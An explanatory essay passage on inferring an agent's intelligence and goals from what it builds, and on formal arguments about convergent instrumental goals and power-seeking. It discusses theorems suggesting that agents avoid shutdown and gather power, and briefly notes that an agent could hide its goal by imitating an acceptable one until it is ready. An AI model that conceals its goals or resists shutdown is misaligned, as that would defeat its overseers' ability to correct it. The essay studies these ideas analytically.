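| 0.0001 | Even |
| 0.0000001 | 1 to 1,000 |

The visitor could therefore overestimate the first probability a hundredfold and still be right to favour builders.

The machine is good evidence of intelligence because it would be much less likely to exist without an intelligent maker, not because it is complex. A pile of mud is also complex, since describing the position of every grain would take a lot of information, but that exact arrangement is about equally improbable whether someone piled up the mud or a river left it there. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's machine gave the opposite example, a salt crystal in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron. Its description is very short, but salt naturally forms cubes, so the crystal almost certainly had a maker.

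### Natural selection and Paley's watch

Critics objected that this argument resembles William Paley's 1802 argument that living things must have a designer, just as a watch found on a heath must have a watchmaker. Darwin later explained how organisms could look designed without a designer. Yudkowsky replied that Paley was right to see that organisms are highly optimised, but wrong to conclude that God was responsible. Alien builders are also a different kind of explanation from God, because we already know that the universe can produce intelligence.

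The visitor must still consider natural selection as an explanation, because it has produced meshing gears in insects and organs that generate electricity in fish. Suppose the prior odds of builders, natural selection and other natural processes are 1 to 10 to 1,000, and the probabilities that each would produce such a machine are 0.1, one in 100,000 and one in ten million. Multiplying each prior by its probability gives 0.1, 0.0001 and 0.0001, so builders are still 500 times as likely as the other two combined.

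If builders and natural selection were equally likely to produce a tiny gear on an animal's leg, however, natural selection would remain ten times as probable an explanation as builders. Natural selection gradually improves things that reproduce, so the visitor should check whether the machine reproduces or is part of something that does.

Even then, the visitor has better evidence of optimisation than of intelligence. Bees build regular hives without planning them, and an alien species might build machines by instinct. To rule this out, the visitor would have to see how the builders cope with a new problem, such as a shortage of the metal they normally use.

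Another critic argued that nobody can call a machine well designed without guessing its function. A bomb is supposed to fly apart, so gears that hold together would be a flaw in it. Holding together therefore doesn't serve every goal, but the inference only requires that it serve enough goals to make the machine much more likely to exist if there were builders than if there were none. The visitor might easily fail to recognise the remains of an exploded bomb as somebody's work.

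One participant reached the same conclusion more simply, arguing that somebody must have made the machine because nothing in nature makes such machines. But this considers only how likely nature is to produce the object, and the inference also depends on how likely builders are to produce it. If the visitor found a strange new mineral, it might also be something that no known process makes. The visitor should then suspect an unknown natural process, unless builders would have had some reason to make the mineral.

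### A definition of convergence

A convergent instrumental goal is a means that serves most of a wide range of final goals. A thought experiment on Arbital makes this more precise. It starts with all the programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in a simple programming language, and treats each one as a utility function that assigns numbers to descriptions of outcomes. It keeps only those that run in a realistic time and allow a realistic search for good policies. It then divides the possible policies into two classes, such as those that gather more energy and those that don't. If the best policy an agent could find falls in the first class for at least 90% of the remaining utility functions, gathering energy is a convergent instrumental goal.

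The 90% threshold is arbitrary, and nobody can do the count. Arbital asks only whether the claim looks true on reflection. The result could also depend on how we weight the programs. If each counts equally, more than 99.9% of them are over 990 bits long before any filtering, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs. Some long programs are roundabout versions of short ones, but an observer who expects compact utilities should still give the short programs more weight than this count does.

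Arbital tests a proposed convergent goal on four very different agents. One wants paperclips, one wants diamonds, one wants a single button to stay pressed as long as possible, and one wants a flourishing civilisation. All four could use more energy. Even the agent with the button could build a fortress around it and store energy for repairs. An agent that wants paperclips made without superconductors is an exception to any claim about superconductors, but such exceptions don't undermine the claim as long as they are rare.

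An observer who sees agents gathering energy shouldn't conclude that they enjoy it. Arbital compares this inference to thinking that everyone on an aeroplane must love buying tickets, when most passengers bought one only to get somewhere. An agent can value a means for its own sake, as people do when they are curious about things they will never use, but pursuing the means doesn't prove it. As with reward shaping, the agent's behaviour could be the same either way.

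### Why "useful for most goals" is not enough

To show that a means is convergent, we have to show that it belongs to the best available policy for most goals, not just that it is better than doing nothing. Suppose a seller offers a plane ticket to San Francisco for $20,000. For almost anyone who wants to go there, buying it is much better than staying at home. But if another seller offers a ticket for $400, hardly anyone should buy the expensive one.

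This is easier to establish for broad classes of means. For most goals, gathering resources is probably better than any policy that gathers none. Mining them with pickaxes is useful too, but some other method is likely to be better. Similarly, an advanced civilisation might have a better way to move energy than superconducting cables, so the visitor shouldn't treat a planet without them as strong evidence that nobody intelligent lives there.

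An observer who can't predict which method an agent will use can still predict a minimum result by considering one narrow method. If a skilled agent that wants iron could get a thousand tonnes by mining with pickaxes, it should get at least that much, whatever method it uses.

### Intelligence as success at shared means

Convergent goals might also provide a measure of intelligence that doesn't depend on the agent's final goal. An agent that wants paperclips isn't stupid for making few staples. Universal intelligence has a similar flaw, because the agent may not want the reward being measured. But an agent that wants staples and one that wants paperclips both have reason to harness energy. One proposal therefore defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals across many environments, so one stroke of bad luck doesn't lower the score much.

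Agents that care little about the future are a problem for this definition. Suppose two agents each have a workshop that makes one paperclip a day. Either can stop work for ten days to build a generator, after which the workshop makes three a day. An agent with a discount factor of γ should build the generator if

3γ¹⁰ > 1

which requires γ to be above about 0.896. An agent with a γ of 0.95 builds it, and one with a γ of 0.8 doesn't. Both make the right choice by their own standards, but only the patient agent gathers more energy. Extreme patience can also lower the score, if an agent spends most of its resources on a remote chance of surviving the end of the universe.

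An agent that wants to die as soon as possible does even worse. If it succeeds at once, it gathers no energy and learns nothing, so it gets the lowest possible score despite reaching its goal perfectly. By this definition, intelligence isn't fully independent of what an agent wants, although Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The proposal includes the caveat that some goals make an agent unusually bad or good at gathering shared means.

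In a one-step task, such as answering a single question, an agent has no later steps to gather resources for. One critic concluded that success at convergent goals can measure the intelligence of some agents but can't define intelligence in general. The proposal's author replied that the cases that matter most, such as inventing new technology, take many steps. For a single question, we could measure accuracy instead, but an agent that deliberately gave wrong answers would then seem stupid.

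The definition can also overrate an agent. An agent that gathers energy forever and never uses it would score very highly, even if it is bad at everything else. A high score is good evidence of skill at gathering the means that the definition counts, but a low score could reflect incompetence, impatience or an unusual goal. The definition therefore works better for recognising capable agents than for ranking them.

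### Ends hidden behind means

Means that serve many goals are good evidence of an agent's competence, but for the same reason they are poor evidence of its final goal. Agent foundations researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a farmer who ploughs a field, sows seed, pulls up weeds, sprays for pests and builds a fence. Each step makes it clearer that the farmer is trying to grow crops, but none shows whether the farmer wants to eat them or sell them, because the work is the same either way.

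By Bayes' rule,

odds of eating to selling after seeing the work = odds before × P(work | eating) / P(work | selling)

If someone with either aim would do this work with probability 0.9, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Another hundred days of the same work wouldn't change them either, although the observer would become even surer that the farmer is competent.

An observer can still learn something about the farmer's goal. Planting crops is evidence against goals that the crops would undermine. If a hated regime seizes whatever the farmers grow, someone determined not to feed it wouldn't plant a field. The farmer's methods may also suit one goal better than another. A small plot with twenty kinds of vegetables suggests the farmer is growing food to eat at home, while a large field of one variety suggests the crop is for sale.

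What an agent gathers reveals much less about its goals when the agent can easily exchange it for something else. A medieval farmer couldn't heat his home with his ox or grind wheat with firewood, so what he stored revealed a lot about his plans. Electricity can both heat a home and grind wheat, so someone's stock of charged batteries reveals much less. Money is similarly versatile, but its form can still be a clue. A traveller who changes a few hundred dollars into local currency probably plans to make small purchases nearby. As technology makes resources easier to convert, observers can infer less about an agent's goals from what it gathers.

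Shared steps also make up more of what an observer sees than their number suggests. Suppose ten agents have different final goals, and each takes ten kinds of steps, eight common to all the agents and two unique to that agent. There are then 28 kinds of steps, of which 20 are unique to one agent. But if an observer watches only one agent, 80% of the kinds of steps it takes are ones that all the others take too.

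Benson-Tilsen suspects that agents can make most of the progress toward many goals through steps those goals have in common. Much of the difficulty lies in preparation. Someone who solves a Rubik's cube at speed, for example, studies it and works out the moves before turning a face. An agent that wants to hide its goal can exploit this by imitating an agent with an acceptable goal until its preparations are complete.

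### Choices that separate the ends

To tell two goals apart, an observer needs a choice where they favour different actions. The farmer might choose between a potato variety that tastes better and one that sells for more. Suppose someone growing potatoes to eat would choose the tastier one 90% of the time, and someone growing them to sell would do so 20% of the time. If the farmer chooses the tastier variety, the odds that the potatoes are for eating rather than selling rise by a factor of 4.5. Three independent choices of the tastier variety would raise the odds by a factor of about 91, while ploughing would leave them unchanged.

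A choice is evidence of an agent's goal only if it would leave the agent worse off under another possible goal. If a farmer choosing between two crop varieties could swap them freely after the harvest, either choice would be reasonable whatever the farmer wanted. The observer should therefore look for actions that are hard to reverse. Turning iron into paperclips is better evidence of a goal than stockpiling iron, because stockpiled iron can also become staples.

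Shortages can also provide evidence about the goal. If the alien machine loses half its power, the parts that the builders keep running are probably closer to what they want than the parts they switch off, although they may be protecting something they need for later. The evidence is clearer near a known deadline, when there is no time left to prepare. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples might both spend years building power stations, but on the last day the first should be making paperclips and the second should be making staples.

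The observer could also give the agent more energy, or any other resource that serves many goals, than it can use. Someone with unlimited energy has no need for a power station's output, so choosing a garden over a power station would be evidence that they value something about the garden. But it is hard to know how much is enough for an unfamiliar agent, and the test fails if the agent doubts that the supply will last.

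### A model of gathering resources

The strength of these inferences depends on how many goals call for the same means. This number affects the probability of 0.1 in the calculation about the alien machine. Most of the formal work on the question comes from a debate about whether advanced AI systems would seek power, but the models apply to any agent that pursues a goal rationally.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the world into regions. An agent can spend resources on actions in each region, and some actions produce new resources. Its utility is the sum of what it gets from the final state of each region. They ask whether the agent will leave alone a region whose state it doesn't care about.

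A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in a region that may need resources to start but returns them all and produces more. Building solar panels is an example, because it takes energy but the panels later produce more than was used. If the agent has the spare resources to start a cheap lunch, at least one of its best strategies gathers resources from that region. If the extra resources would also let the agent do better in other regions than it could using only the resources there, every best strategy gathers resources from the cheap lunch's region.

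The result still holds if the agent cares a little about leaving the region as it is. Suppose the agent can get a utility of 10 from the other regions without outside resources, and 13 with the proceeds of a cheap lunch. The agent will gather resources in the region if the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most 2, but the theorem no longer guarantees this if the state can change it by 4.

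Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with regions made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and gives one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region of three 0s but not about a second region, which also has three bits. Without using the second region, the best it can do is burn one 0 and flip another, which gives a single 1. If it burns the three bits in the second region, it can flip all three 0s.

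The model supports the claim that capable agents gather resources that are useful and easy to acquire. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the mathematics isn't difficult and may seem trivial to anyone who already finds the claim obvious. They also point out that the model is limited because it assumes the agent is a perfect maximiser, the regions are neatly separated, and the agent stands outside the world it acts on. For the alien machine, the visitor would also need to know whether gears and cables are useful and easy to acquire on that planet, which no theorem about agents can establish.

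### Counting utility functions

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues counted how many utility functions favour a choice that keeps more options open. Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to outcome A, or right, where it can then choose B or C. The outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible utility functions. The best outcome is on the right in four of them, so two thirds favour going right.

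Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for Markov decision processes. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the result applies when the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, and the agent can't reach either set of states by any other route. For any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards among the states favour the action with more options as favour the other. Shutdown leaves an agent in a single state forever, so most shufflings favour avoiding it.

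One move to the right is weak evidence of skill, though. An agent that tossed a coin at the start would go right half the time, so the move multiplies the odds that the agent is skilled by only 4/3. Ten such moves in independent choices would multiply them by about 18. With 99 outcomes on the right instead of two, each move would multiply the odds by 1.98, and ten would multiply them by more than 900. The factor for one choice cannot exceed 2, because a coin-tossing agent would still go right half the time. The alien machine is much stronger evidence because chance would very rarely produce it.

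The count also doesn't distinguish competent agents from incompetent ones. An agent that always brings about the outcome it likes least would go right two thirds of the time too, because that outcome is on the right in four of the six orders. So would an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random and goes to it. Keeping options open therefore isn't enough to show that an agent will use them well.

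### The cost of the means

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reaches a weaker result about agents with randomly chosen desires. He finds that rationality makes them somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and give them more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or gathering resources. The biases he does find are modest. He counts one of n actions as convergent if its probability is above 1/n, so a convergent action can still have a probability below one half.

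One reason for the difference is that Gallow separates what would be valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather spend the time on other things. Similarly, if an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, better technology and more energy might make the trip faster, but the time spent getting them would delay the delivery.

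Even preserving one's desires can sometimes be a bad idea. Gallow imagines an agent that wants to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing the left button makes it want to push only the right one, and pushing the right button makes it want to push only the left one. Pushing the left button now satisfies its present desire, even though doing so changes that desire. More generally, Gallow proves that for any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each action. He acknowledges that such exceptions don't refute a claim about most desires.

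His results are less damaging to the inference about the alien machine than they might seem. Gallow considers every possible way of assigning values to complete ways the world could be, and nearly all of these have no short description. The visitor assumes that the builders' goal is regular, and Yudkowsky doubted that gears and cables would be useful for completely disordered goals. But a goal with a short description can still be unambitious, as in the milk example. The visitor's probability of 0.1 therefore depends on the share of compact goals that are worth building a large machine for. With the other figures unchanged, the evidence favours builders as long as the average probability is above one in 10,000. Predicting that builders will make such a machine requires a much higher probability.

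### When power can't be ranked

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the case for convergence with weaker assumptions. He represents an agent's power by the set of lotteries over final outcomes that it can choose from. He then imagines a utility function drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome over another, rules out no range of utilities, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence for a choice between two situations:

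- **Weak:** the agent is at least as likely to choose the situation with more power.
- **Strict:** the agent is more likely to choose it.
- **Absolute:** the agent chooses it with probability 1.

If one situation offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, the preference for it is strict. The preference isn't absolute, because the agent may not want the extra lottery. It becomes absolute when the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, because the agent can then always shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

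Gallow warns that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is valuable, just as it is trivially true that free birthday candles are never a disadvantage. Tarsney, discussing a slightly different definition, replies that such simple results still have consequences. An agent that gains from having more power should be willing to take some risk to get it. Suppose its present situation is worth 0.6, a more powerful one is worth 0.9, and a failed attempt is worth 0. The agent should try if the chance of failure is below a third.

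But many situations can't be ranked by power unless the observer knows something about the agent's goals. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two options, which we illustrate with ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8.3% each. The table shows the expected utility of each option for two kinds of agent.

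| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Likes nine outcomes and dislikes one | 1 | 0.92 |
| Likes one outcome and dislikes nine | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Tarsney's assumptions about random utilities allow both kinds. So an observer who knows nothing else can't tell which option a random agent is more likely to choose, and neither choice would be evidence of greater skill.

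The problem mostly disappears when an agent can gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want this unless they expect to do well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Tarsney thinks this convergence on seeking power may predict much less in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up things like a quiet life. For the same reason, if we didn't know the builders' goal, a machine that gives them control over a whole planet would be easier to explain than one that gives them a slight advantage over their neighbours.

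### How much a count can show

Thorstad mainly targets the argument that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, which requires much more than the visitor's inference does. But two of his objections also apply to counts of utility functions in general.

Thorstad asks what would happen if we replaced the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each state, it might count sheep in a slightly different way. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most shufflings of the rewards favour going there. In the example with A, B and C, adding 97 such states would put the best of the 100 outcomes in Dreamland 97% of the time. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case it would be easy to lure dangerous agents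 there. Or they can reply that a sensible agent would value all these states about equally, in which case counting states no longer shows that agents would avoid being shut down.

The second reply seems right, and it fits well with compact utilities. A utility function with a short description usually gives similar values to states that differ only in how the agent counts sheep. Shuffling the utilities destroys this regularity. Specifying one order of 100 outcomes takes about 525 bits, so most shuffled versions of a simple utility function aren't simple. An observer who favours short descriptions should therefore give them little weight. This removes the artificial attraction of Dreamland, but it also means the visitor can't get the probability of 0.1 from Turner's count.

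Thorstad also objects that shuffled utilities are weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a utility function that favours robbery, but his upbringing and capacity for moral learning made it very unlikely that he would end up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of shuffled functions that favour a crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

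Given his reason for treating outcomes symmetrically, Tarsney could reply that the random utility function represents the observer's ignorance, so it need not describe how the agent got its goals. On this view, someone who knows nothing about Thorstad could start from a symmetric distribution, but should abandon it after learning how he grew up. Tarsney agrees that the goals of real AI systems may be far from random. The visitor to the alien planet can also improve on the initial estimate by studying the builders' history. If the builders descend from animals that had to store food for long winters, they may be more likely than most agents to build up energy reserves, and may even value them for their own sake. The machine would then be easier to explain, but the visitor could learn even less from its energy stores about what else the builders want.
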